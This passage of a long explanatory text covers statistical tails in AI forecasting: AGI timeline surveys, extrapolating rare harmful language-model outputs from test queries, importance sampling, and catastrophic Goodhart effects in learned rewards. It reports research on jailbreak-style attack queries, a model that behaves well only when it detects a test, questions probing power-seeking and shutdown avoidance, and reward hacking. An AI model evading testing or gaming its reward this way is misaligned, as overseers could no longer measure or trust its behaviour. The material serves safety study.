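| 50% | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 90% | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 99% | 85 | 88 | 106 | 136 |

The four curves reach 70% within about two years of one another. But the chance of arrival within two years is 3.3% under the Weibull and 0.06% under the lognormal, a factor of about 50. Someone deciding whether to prepare for a very early arrival would be relying on a number that the expert never gave. The median answer for a 10% chance was 5 years, which is closer to the Weibull and gamma curves, but it doesn't show which curve is right at 1%. Surveys should therefore ask about the early years directly.

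### Leaving room for "never"

All these curves also eventually approach 100%, because the total probability in a proper distribution is 100%. Anyone who fits a gamma to a forecast therefore assumes that the event will happen some day, even if the expert thinks it might not.

Recording "never" as 100 million years keeps the answer in the data, and Grace and colleagues found that the exact number made little difference to their results. However, respondents could say "never" only by writing it in a box meant for a number. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports an older survey, from 2012 and 2013, in which respondents could tick "never" for each of the three probabilities.

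The mathematics is simple. Let q be the probability that the event never happens, and let G(t) be an ordinary distribution for the date if it does. Then

F(t) = (1 − q) × G(t)

and the curve levels off at 1 − q. If q is 20%, the chance of arrival by the median of G is 40%, and the overall chance reaches 50% only when G reaches 62.5%. If q is more than 50%, the forecast has no median date at all.

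The extra parameter also improves the fit. The ordinary gamma did not fit the answers of the expert who gave 10% within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 100. A gamma with q = 10% matches all three almost exactly, because nearly all of the other 90% falls well before year 100. But the expert may have meant that the last 10% would come in the following century. The three answers are consistent with both "never" and "much later", so a q estimated from them depends on the shape of the gamma as much as on the expert's opinion.

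It is better to ask for q, or something close to it. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel two separate questions about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI that outperforms all but the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert put the chance that most panelists will agree it exists before 2100 at 80%. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050. Together these answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050, whereas quoting the median date alone would suggest 50%.

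### A simulated forecast

A forecaster can also estimate the quantities that the date depends on and simulate the date from them. The best-known example is a 2025 model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI companies automate their own research. Starting from METR's time horizons, the forecasters estimated how long a horizon an AI system would need to replace an AI company's best programmers, and how soon the trend would reach that horizon. They gave an 80% range for each uncertain input, such as the required horizon and the current doubling time, and a Monte Carlo simulation drew values from lognormals fitted to those ranges.

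An 80% range from a to b puts a at the 10% quantile and b at the 90% quantile. Each is 1.2816 standard deviations from the centre on the logarithmic scale, so

μ = (ln a + ln b)/2 and σ = (ln b − ln a)/2.563

Fitting a lognormal to a range of 2 to 50 months, for example, gives a median of 10 months (the square root of 2 × 50), a mean of 22 months, and a 1% chance of more than 186 months. The forecaster chose only the 2 and the 50. Someone who thinks 20 months is the most sensible middle value can't express that with a lognormal fitted to this range.

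The critics objected more to the growth curve. In some runs the horizon grew exponentially, and in others each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous blogger, argued in a long critique that the accelerating curve had little justification in theory or data and that it drove the results. One of titotal's complaints was that the starting horizon hardly affects the date under this curve.

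The arithmetic supports the complaint. In the previous section's example, where the first doubling takes four months, n doublings take 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months, so eight doublings take 23 months. If today's horizon were a thousand times shorter, the forecast would include ten more doublings, but they would add only 11 months, compared with 40 if every doubling took four months. Measuring horizons more accurately would therefore do little to improve a forecast that uses the accelerating curve, while assuming a different percentage for the speed-up would change it a lot.

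Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the model, agreed that titotal had found real errors, and he corrected them. But he defended the acceleration with METR's argument that an AI system able to do everything people can would have an infinite horizon. That is a good reason to expect acceleration eventually, but it doesn't show that the acceleration has already begun or that 10% is the right figure.

The group released a new model at the end of December 2025 and used it for its forecasts in 2026. Horizons in this version depend on the computing power and research effort that go into AI, and AI systems add to that effort as they improve. Users can now change an explicit input for whether each doubling gets easier or harder. The new model's date for the full automation of programming was about three years later than the old model's, mostly because partly automated research speeds up progress less in the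 new model.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, also published his own distribution for when AI will be at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In early 2026 its peak was in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. The distribution has a long right tail, so its most likely year comes before its median. A similar gap caused confusion about *AI 2027*. Many people took the year in its title as the forecast, but when it appeared, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

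## Forecasting rare harmful outputs from the worst test results

The survey answers in the previous section covered the middle of the distribution, but a developer who tests a language model for harmful answers may not find a single one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. By the rule of three, a thousand tests without a failure can't rule out millions of failures a day in deployment.

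Even when no test query produces a harmful answer, the results contain more information than a count of zero, because some queries come closer to producing one than others. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, measure how close each query came and use extreme value theory to extrapolate from those that came closest.

### How the largest value grows

Extreme value theory describes how the largest of n independent draws behaves as n grows. Subtract a suitable number from the maximum and divide by another, with both numbers depending on n. If the distribution of the result settles down at all, it settles to a member of one family:

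P(rescaled maximum ≤ x) = exp(−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ))

The shape parameter ξ (the Greek letter xi) describes the tail of the original distribution. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−e^(−x)). The sign of ξ gives three limiting forms:

- The Fréchet form has ξ above 0 and comes from power-law tails, with ξ = 1/α. If the sample grows tenfold, the typical maximum grows by a factor of 10^ξ.
- The Gumbel form has ξ = 0 and comes from the exponential, gamma, Gaussian and lognormal, among others. For the exponential, each tenfold increase in the sample adds the same amount to the typical maximum.
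- The reverse Weibull form has ξ below 0 and comes from distributions with an upper limit, such as the beta. The maximum creeps up towards that limit.

The same ξ governs the values above a high threshold u. For nearly all the usual continuous families, the amount by which a value exceeds u approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale, and at ξ = 0 the formula becomes the exponential, e^(−y/σ). With σ = 1, the chance that an excess is greater than 10 is 2.8% for ξ = 0.5 and 0.0045% for ξ = 0. For ξ = −0.2 it is zero, because no excess can be greater than 5.

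These results let an analyst model the tail without knowing the rest of the distribution. But they are limit results, so they don't determine how high the threshold must be in practice. A higher threshold improves the approximation but leaves fewer observations to fit.

### From test queries to a forecast

A language model generates words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces the harmful behaviour its elicitation probability, p. A tester can estimate p by sampling many answers to the query. For one specific harmful sentence, the tester can instead multiply the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive word, which takes less computation and works even if p is far too small for sampling.

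The next step converts each p to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, 1% has −1.53, and 50% has 0.37. The double logarithm stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line, so any extrapolated score corresponds to a valid probability.

Jones and colleagues then assume that the scores have an exponential tail (ξ = 0), so the logarithm of the survival function is a straight line at high scores:

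ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

To fit a and b, they take the ten highest scores among m test queries and estimate S for the i-th highest as i/m. The worst of n future queries should be roughly the one-in-n query, so they set S = 1/n and solve for the score:

ψ = −(ln n + b)/a

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The tenth most dangerous has an elicitation probability of one in a million, the most dangerous has one in 10,000, and the eight between them lie on the line. As the score rises from −2.63 to −2.22, ln S falls from −4.61 to −6.91, which gives a = −5.68 and b = −19.5. For 100,000 queries, ln n is 11.5 and the forecast score is −1.41. This score converts back to a probability of p = exp(−e^1.41), or 1.7%.

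A quicker way to get the same answer is to use the fact that each tenfold increase in n along this line multiplies ln p by the same factor, here 2/3. The probabilities are then 10⁻⁶ for the one-in-100 query, 10⁻⁴ for the one-in-1,000 query, 10⁻²·⁶⁷ for the one-in-10,000 query, and 10⁻¹·⁷⁸ for the one-in-100,000 query.

The same line answers two other questions. One is how many queries produce the behaviour routinely. In the example, about one query in 2.6 million has an elicitation probability above 10%. The other is the chance of at least one harmful answer when each of n queries gets a single answer:

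1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The line implies about 1.3 harmful answers per million queries. That gives a 73% chance of at least one harmful answer in a million queries, even though the worst of those queries typically has a p of only 6.5%. More than 90% of the harmful answers would come from queries rarer than one in 1,000, so the forecast depends almost entirely on the part of the line beyond the test data.

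Jones and colleagues expect ξ = 0 by analogy with language model training. As developers train a model for longer, the logarithm of its prediction error falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the training effort. Taking the worst of n queries is also a kind of optimisation, so −ln p might fall in the same way as n grows. This is a reasonable guess rather than a derivation, so the case for the straight line depends on how well it predicts.

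### Tests on larger held-out sets

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries on each of 19 topics, all attempts to get harmful chemical or biological information. They fitted the line to a small set of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared its forecast with a much larger held-out set, mostly of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude and the base models behind them.

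For comparison, they also fitted a Gaussian to all the scores in the small set, which amounts to treating −ln p as lognormal. The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was too high or too low by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Straight line | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
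| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The straight line did better than the lognormal each time, but the comparison doesn't separate two differences between the methods. The lognormal is a different family of distributions, and it is also fitted to the whole sample, so the many ordinary queries determine its tail. A lognormal fitted only to the top ten scores might have done better.

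An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, or a factor of about 3,000. Many of these misses may be harmless, since some of the true probabilities were below 10⁻²⁰ and the average error in the probability itself was under 2 percentage points. Larger test sets improved the line's forecasts more than the lognormal's. In safety work, a forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, and the line's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the lognormal's.

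The probability of one exact sentence is a poor measure of harm, because a model can give the same information in many wordings. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and searched them for a telltale keyword. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 when the highest probability in the test set was used as the forecast, without extrapolation. When no test query reached a probability of 50% but a later query did, the extrapolated line correctly predicted that one would three times out of four.

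The experimenters also tried queries that were not attacks. Claude answered multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself, under up to 100,000 different sets of standing instructions. The line's forecasts of the highest probability were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the lognormal. When they combined the answers to ten questions at a time, the two methods did about equally well.

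All these tests extrapolate by a factor of 1,000 at most. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion requires a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues think the method would extend to such scales, since the line on a logarithmic plot only has to be a little longer. But nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far, and even a slight bend would cause a larger error the further the line is extended.

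### What happens if the tail is not straight

We can see how much a bend matters by drawing other tails through the two known points from the worked example, the one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 queries.

| Query | Bounded tail, ξ = −0.2 | Gaussian | Straight line, ξ = 0 | Power-law tail, ξ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| One in 100,000 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.7% | 17% |
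| One in a million | 0.4% | 2.2% | 6.5% | 71% |
| One in a billion | 0.8% | 14% | 45% | nearly 100% |

If ξ = −0.2, no query has an elicitation probability above 1%, but if ξ = 0.2, some queries produce the harmful answer almost every time. Ten scores are too few to distinguish these cases, because near ξ = 0 the standard error of an estimate of ξ from the top k scores is about 1/√k, which is 0.32 for ten scores. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes about 100 scores from the tail, which requires a test set many times larger.

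The Gaussian column looks odd at first because the Gaussian also belongs to the Gumbel class. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains that membership of this class guarantees only that the logarithm of the survival function looks straight over a short stretch. For a Gaussian, that logarithm falls roughly like −x²/2, so it keeps getting steeper. The straight line suits exponential and gamma tails, but not Gaussian, lognormal, Pareto or bounded ones.

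Schwarzer and Niekum also found that the method is biased even if the tail is perfectly exponential. When the top ten scores are used to forecast the worst score in a larger set, the forecast exceeds the actual worst score by an average of 0.8 units for a set ten times larger, 1.5 units for one 100 times larger, and 2.3 units for one 1,000 times larger. One unit is the score increase that divides S by e (2.72). A million simulated forecasts at each ratio confirmed these calculated averages.

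Part of the reason is how the method fits the line. The scores vary by chance, but the regression treats them as exact and attributes all the error to ln S. This flattens the line, much as noise in the task lengths flattened METR's success curves. A flatter line reaches 1/n at a higher score. In the worked example, the one-in-100,000 query has a true probability of 1.7%, but the average forecast score would correspond to a probability of about 6%.

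Curvature in the tail adds a second error to this bias. If the tail falls faster than an exponential, as a Gaussian does, the line overshoots even more. If the tail falls more slowly, the two errors partly cancel, and if it is heavy enough, the forecast is too low.

A tendency to forecast too much risk is safer than the reverse, and it fits the finding of Jones and colleagues that only a third of their forecasts were too low. It is still a drawback when forecasts guide decisions. They used the forecasts to choose which of two models should write attack queries on a fixed budget. The choice was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often, and it was right 79% of the time when the true results differed by more than a factor of 100. The forecasts were too high in this test as well, and increasingly so at longer range.

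### A dangerous kind of query that the test set missed

The method underestimates risk most when deployment includes a rare, dangerous kind of query that the test set lacks. Suppose one query in 20,000 uses a trick that produces the harmful answer 90% of the time, and the rest follow the line from the worked example. A test set of 1,000 queries has a 95% chance of containing no such query, while a deployment of 100,000 has a 99% chance of containing at least one. If the test set has none and the deployment has at least one, the method forecasts a 1.7% chance that the worst deployment query produces a harmful answer, when the actual chance is 90%. In a million queries, the trick adds an average of 45 harmful answers to the 1.3 forecast.

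The ten highest scores would be the same with or without the trick in circulation, so no curve fitted to them could reveal it, whatever the value of ξ. The developer needs more queries, or more varied ones. With random sampling, the developer needs about 60,000 queries for a 95% chance of including the trick at least once, and about 200,000 to expect ten examples.

Schwarzer and Niekum looked for signs of these problems in WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with a chatbot. They calculated several measures for the opening messages, including the length of the reply, its toxicity according to an automatic classifier, and the chance that a small language model would begin its reply with an offensive word. Then they used samples of 5,000 messages to forecast the highest value among 50,000.

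An exponential tail would give an average error of +0.8 units. The actual averages ranged from −0.7 for the total improbability of a reply to +2.5 for toxicity. Toxicity, length and offensive words all behaved as if they had an upper limit, which makes the line overshoot. Raising the sample from 1,000 to 25,000, with the forecast always reaching ten times further, brought only one measure closer to +0.8. A developer therefore can't check the line on one measure or at one sample size and assume it holds for others. But none of these measures is a serious harm, so they don't show whether forecasts of serious harms would be too high or too low.

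### Training a model to have a predictable tail

Since the tail is a property of the model, a developer can try to change it. Schwarzer and Niekum trained models to reduce the squared error of the forecast. At each training step, they randomly split a pool of queries into a small test set and a larger deployment set. They then fitted the line to the test set and penalised its errors on the deployment set.

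Without constraints, this training often made a model more predictable by making it worse, since a model that fails everywhere is easy to forecast. The researchers therefore blocked any change that would raise the risk from an individual query.

In the main experiment, a small language model had to keep a one-word password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks optimised by a search program, so a test set of 44 prompts usually had none and a deployment set of 891 usually had some. The training reduced the squared error of the forecast for the worst prompt about 60-fold on passwords the model had not seen in training, compared with less than 20-fold for ordinary safety training on the same prompts. Both kinds of training cut the chance of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, but ordinary safety training changed the model's behaviour in normal conversations over 100 times as much.

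With a model about 13 times larger, the forecast improved only 1.4-fold over three runs, mainly because it had been better to begin with. In a second setting, where a program learned to cross a grid without stepping on traps, forecast training and ordinary training improved the forecast about equally until both got a further statistical correction.

The held-out test used new passwords but the same kinds of attack as in training. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can straighten a tail for attacks they already know about, but not that the forecast would hold for a new kind of attack.

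### Estimating small probabilities directly

Another approach is to make the rare event common in the test and then correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. If p(x) is the true probability of an input x, and q(x) is its probability under a distribution chosen by the tester, then

P(event) = average of p(x)/q(x) over samples from q, counting only those in which the event occurs

Suppose the event has a true chance of one in 10 million, and the tester samples the inputs that cause it a million times as often as they occur in actual use. About one sample in ten produces the event, and the tester gives each of those samples a weight of one millionth. A thousand samples produce about 100 events, so the estimated chance is 100 × 10⁻⁶ / 1,000, or 10⁻⁷. The tester doesn't need to assume anything about the shape of the tail.

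*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), from the Alignment Research Center, compared this approach with fitting a distribution. Wu and Hilton tested how often random input would make a particular word the most likely next one in three very small language models. They used 4.3 billion runs to find the true probabilities, which lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then gave each method only 65,536 runs to estimate these probabilities.

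The simplest extrapolation fitted a Gaussian to the gap between the target word's internal score and the highest score of any word, then calculated the chance that the gap closes. It was barely better than guessing the same probability for every word. Another method split the model's internal state into two parts, assumed they were independent, and combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. It did better than the Gaussian but worse than both versions of importance sampling.

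Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with a loss that depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate:

loss = true/estimate − ln(true/estimate) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. Squared error would barely distinguish one tiny probability from another. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a wider family of such losses and an estimator that splits a small probability into a product of larger ones. If a tenth of the inputs that reach each of six successive score levels pass it, the event has a probability of one in a million, and a few hundred samples are enough to estimate each factor roughly.

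Those inputs were random strings of words, and the event was a single word. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) studied whole passages. It estimated how often a small model that writes children's stories would produce text that is very hard to read, according to a standard index based on word and sentence length. The method repeatedly cuts a story at a random point, has the model rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the new version with a bias towards high index values. Reweighting then removes the bias.

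For the same amount of generated text, this method reached much further into the tail than ordinary sampling. The lay summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* says 8 million stories were enough to study events with an estimated chance of one in a hundred trillion. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of the runs, some estimates in the far tail changed by nearly 100%, so the researchers trust only the order of magnitude of those estimates.

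Unlike a fitted line, the method also produces examples. Many of the "hard" stories were nonsense in which a name repeats one syllable dozens of times. Someone who saw only a forecast of the index might have concluded that the model sometimes writes at university level.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) also use the model's own partial answers in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. Their method regularly shifts sampling toward the partial answers that look more likely to end in the rare event. They report that it is more efficient and reliable than ordinary sampling on safety-related tasks, including with large modern models.

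These methods complement straight-line extrapolation more than they compete with it. Dorman and colleagues estimate the chance of a rare answer to one fixed prompt, whereas Jones and colleagues extrapolate from a few prompts to many. Both groups suggest combining the two, using importance sampling to get accurate elicitation probabilities for the test queries and the straight line to extrapolate from them to more queries.

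### What no extrapolation can detect

Importance sampling can also miss whole kinds of failure. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the tester's distribution has to cover every region where failures occur, and that designing one usually requires the knowledge the tester is trying to gain. If the distribution misses a region, the estimate is too low, and the tester can't tell this from the samples.

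A held-out test doesn't detect a change in the queries either. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the same language model wrote both the small and large query sets from the same instructions. Real attackers change their approach when it fails, and ordinary users find new uses for a model as it improves. Jones and colleagues suggest measuring elicitation probabilities during deployment and updating the forecast as queries arrive. That would detect a gradual change, but it might miss a new attack that succeeds on the first try.

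The measure of harm can have gaps too. If a keyword search misses a harmful answer, that answer's elicitation probability is measured as zero, and extending the line to a billion queries carries the error into the forecast. Harm that builds up over a long conversation, or over many separate actions by an AI agent, may not appear in the score of any single query.

The hardest case is a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test. Every test query could then have a negligible elicitation probability, and the ten highest scores would reflect only how the model behaves under testing. Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the chance of catastrophic behaviour over an input distribution broad enough to give some probability to anything the model could encounter in use. But if the behaviour depends on a cue that nobody can guess, importance sampling would find no examples. Wu and Hilton compare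 this to a cryptographic hash function. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output, but the chance of that output is easy to calculate by treating the function as random. They therefore remain interested in methods that use a model's internal state, even though importance sampling outperformed theirs.

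## Errors in a learned reward: why the weight of the tail decides the result

The previous section treated extreme outputs as rare accidents. Training can make them common, because it pushes a language model towards whatever scores highest. If the scores contain errors, training also pushes the model towards answers that score higher than they deserve. The damage depends largely on how heavy the tail of the error distribution is.

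In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers from a language model, and developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. The reward model scores every answer, and the developers train the language model to score highly. The scores are imperfect because the comparisons are limited and people have biases. Accuracy on those comparisons is limited reassurance because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, training changes which answers the language model gives, and the reward model may be wrong about the new ones. The language model can end up writing repetitive or long-winded answers that score well but that people dislike.

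Developers therefore penalise the language model for moving away from its starting point, the base model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

Here P(x) is the trained model's probability of giving answer x, and Q(x) is the base model's. The unit is the nat. If a trained model gives one kind of answer half the time, the base model gave it once in 1,000, and nothing else has changed, the KL divergence is 2.8 nats. Training then tries to maximise

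expected reward − β × KL

where a larger β keeps the model closer to the base model.

### How much of a high score is real

Write the observed reward as U = V + X, where V is the answer's true value and X is the error. Suppose V and X are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, and consider only answers with a reward of u. An answer worth v must have an error of u − v, so the density of v is proportional to

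e^(−v²/2) × e^(−(u − v)²/2) = e^(−u²/4) × e^(−(v − u/2)²)

The first factor on the right doesn't depend on v, and the second is a Gaussian centred on u/2, so on average half of a high reward is true value.

Now keep the same V but give the error a Pareto distribution with tail index 2 and a minimum of 1. Its density falls like 1/x³, so the density of v is proportional to

e^(−v²/2) / (u − v)³

V nearly always lies between −3 and 3. At u = 100, the factor 1/(u − v)³ is only 20% larger at v = 3 than at v = −3, so the high reward hardly changes the distribution of V. V averages about 3/u, or 0.03, so almost all of the reward is error.

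The Laplace distribution, a two-sided exponential with density proportional to e^(−|x|), lies between these cases.

| Observed reward | Average true value, Gaussian error | Laplace error | Pareto error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 1 | 0.003 |

For a given reward, one more unit of true value means the error is one unit smaller, and the columns differ because the distributions differ in how much more probable that smaller error is. A Gaussian error of 99 is e^99.5 times as probable as one of 100, so a high reward is strong evidence of value. For the Laplace the ratio is always e, and for the Pareto it is only 1.03. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) derives the same three patterns for true values with an upper limit. As the score rises, the expected value climbs to that limit under Gaussian error, levels off below it under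 Laplace error, and returns to the average under heavy-tailed error.

### Why a rare extreme costs little KL

A KL penalty doesn't prevent this if the reward has a heavy tail. Suppose the base model's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t², and training raises the chance of a reward above 1,000 from one in a million to one in a hundred but leaves the model otherwise unchanged. Rewards above 1,000 average 2,000 under this distribution, so the expected reward rises by about 20, while the KL divergence is only 0.08 nats.

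Raising the chance of a reward above a million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000 also adds about 20 to the expected reward, but with an even smaller KL divergence of 0.00015 nats. The divergence is roughly the new probability times the logarithm of the factor by which it grew. Compared with the previous example, the new probability is 1,000 times smaller, while the logarithm rises only from 9 to 16.

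If the reward were a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, adding 20 to its mean would require a KL divergence of at least 200 nats. For an exponential tail, raising the chance of a reward above t to 10/t requires close to 10 nats when t is large, and increasing t further doesn't reduce that amount. The exponential is therefore the dividing line, as it is in the definition of a heavy tail.

### The catastrophic Goodhart theorems

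*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves theorems that formalize this arithmetic. If the base model's reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then however high the target and however small the KL limit, some trained model has an expected reward above the target and a KL divergence below the limit. The proof for language models assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text, but not that value and error are independent.

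If true value is light-tailed, a small KL divergence can raise its average only slightly. When value is light-tailed but error is heavy-tailed, expected reward can therefore grow without limit while expected value ends up no higher than the base model's. Kwa and colleagues call this failure to gain any value "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

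The optimistic theorem needs more conditions. Value and error must both be light-tailed and independent, value must have no upper limit, and the reward must have a continuous distribution. Expected value then grows without limit as β falls towards zero. The best model's probability for each answer is the base model's probability times e^(U/β), up to a constant. Since U = V + X, this factor splits into e^(V/β) × e^(X/β), so when V and X are independent, V shifts exactly as it would if there were no error. If V and X are both standard Gaussians, the average value becomes 1/β and the KL divergence 1/β², so lowering β from 1 to 0.1 raises the average value from 1 to 10.

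This argument also assumes that a best model exists. The highest achievable objective is β ln E[e^(U/β)], where E is the average over the base model's answers. If U is heavy-tailed, that average is infinite for every β, so no best model exists, however strong the penalty. For a Laplace error with scale 1, the average is infinite once β falls below 1. So the optimistic theorem strictly requires tails thinner than every exponential.

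Two further theorems cover selection without a KL penalty, where only answers with rewards above a threshold are kept. Both assume that error and value are independent. As the threshold rises, the expected value of the selected answers approaches the average over all answers if the error is heavy-tailed and the value's tail is sufficiently lighter. It grows without limit if the error's tail is lighter than every exponential and value has no upper bound.

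### Measured tails of reward models

Whether the pessimistic theorems apply depends on how actual reward models behave. In 2024, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a small OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 strings of random tokens (word fragments), and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat.

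Kwa and colleagues judged the tails using quantile plots and the Hill estimator. The Hill estimator uses the largest values to estimate the weight of a power-law tail, and its estimate should stabilize if the tail is a power law. The small model's scores on random strings and Starling's scores on Llama's texts both looked roughly Gaussian. Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. They gave more weight to the results on Llama's texts, because RLHF starts from a model that writes sensibly, and concluded that the reward, and so probably the error, was light-tailed.

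They also used a search program to look for texts that Starling overrated. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for Llama's texts, but its probability under Llama was e^−1340. A model that produced it 1% of the time would gain 0.026 in expected reward, with a KL divergence from Llama of 13.35 nats. With the same KL divergence, a model could produce only texts from the top one in 630,000 by reward, which would gain far more.

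These results are weak evidence about the far tail. If one answer in 100,000 had an enormous reward, a sample of 16,000 would have an 85% chance of missing every such answer, yet a trained model could give them 1% of the time while diverging from the original model by 0.06 nats. The search reached further into the tail, but it ignored how improbable each text was, and the texts that matter most combine a very high reward with only moderate improbability. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search all of the more than 10^2000 possible strings. The rewards of a finite set of strings can't strictly have a heavy tail, so the practical question is whether the tail looks heavy over the range that training can reach.

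Simulations of best-of-N selection by Gui and colleagues show that the effect of a heavy tail can appear late. This method generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With power-law errors of tail index 2.5 to 6, the selected answer's true value peaked and then fell before N reached 512. With a tail index of 30, it was still rising at 512, although in theory it must eventually fall. Gui and colleagues also prove that no finite set of answers can rule out a later fall.

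### Newer reward models

Tests since the 2024 measurements give a more mixed picture. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) computed Hill estimates from 1,024 answers to each of 500 prompts and found tails ranging from light to heavy. But they first scaled the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so "heavy" in their paper means that many answers score close to the maximum, which isn't evidence of a power law. In their tests on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, best-of-N typically improved accuracy at first and then reduced it as N approached 1,024.

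Gui and colleagues checked whether the highest-scoring answers were correct, using public data on 13 open reward models and five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of answers by score was at least as accurate as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in programming. Picking the top-scoring program with the reward model Starling-7B lowered the share of correct programs by 16.5 percentage points compared with picking at random. Starling-7B may be the model that Kwa and colleagues had judged light-tailed.

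The accuracy of a reward model's top-scoring answers predicted these failures well, and so did an ordinary measure of how often the model ranks a right answer above a wrong one. The spread of the model's scores in the tail did not predict them, so a developer can't rule out these failures by plotting the scores alone and has to check whether the top-scoring answers are correct.

### When error depends on value

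Optimising a learned reward can fail even when its errors appear to have light tails, because real errors are probably not independent of value. Kwa and colleagues think this dependence explains why Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in earlier experiments that too much optimisation made answers worse.

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which every error is light-tailed and averages zero at each level of value. Value is a standard Gaussian. Answers worth between −1 and 1 have a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others have none. A reward of 10 could come from an answer worth 10, but it is far more likely to come from an answer in that range with a large error. As the reward rises, the average value therefore stops growing. Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0, but the formula used above gives 1, because answers near the top of the range need slightly smaller errors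 to reach the same reward.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out when such a reversal happens for right and wrong answers. Suppose the scores of both are Gaussian, with the right answers' mean higher but the wrong answers' standard deviation larger. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at about

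N = exp((μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₂ − σ₁)²))

where 1 stands for right answers and 2 for wrong ones. If right answers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong ones have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.25, this happens at about 3,000 answers. With a standard deviation of 1.5 for the wrong answers, it happens at about seven. A small test would miss the first problem entirely, although no tail in the example is heavy.

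Value may have a heavy tail too. In *catastrophic goodhart in rl with kl penalty*, an online discussion of the theorems, one commenter expects value and error to have similarly heavy tails and argues that almost any outcome is possible if they are not independent. Even if they are independent, a heavy tail in value changes the result. If both have the same Pareto tail, a very high reward usually comes from one extreme component, which is equally likely to be value or error. On average, half the reward is value, as in the Gaussian case, but about half the selected answers are excellent and the rest are ordinary.

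### Limiting the reward or changing the penalty

The most direct remedy is to cap the reward, since a bounded reward has no heavy tail. But a very high cap changes little. In the earlier example, capping rewards at 1,000 would still let a model gain 10 in reward with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. A low cap can discard important information. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program, which would have no reason to avoid huge losses if they counted the same as moderate ones.

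Developers also use rewards from AI judges and from programs that check answers, as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes. A reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail has no tail, but the checker can still pass a wrong answer. The KL-penalised optimum raises the probability of every passing answer by the same factor. If the base model solves a task once in 100 attempts and gets a wrong answer past the checker once in 1,000, one in 11 passing answers will be wrong. If it solves the task only once in a million attempts, 99.9% of passing answers will be wrong.
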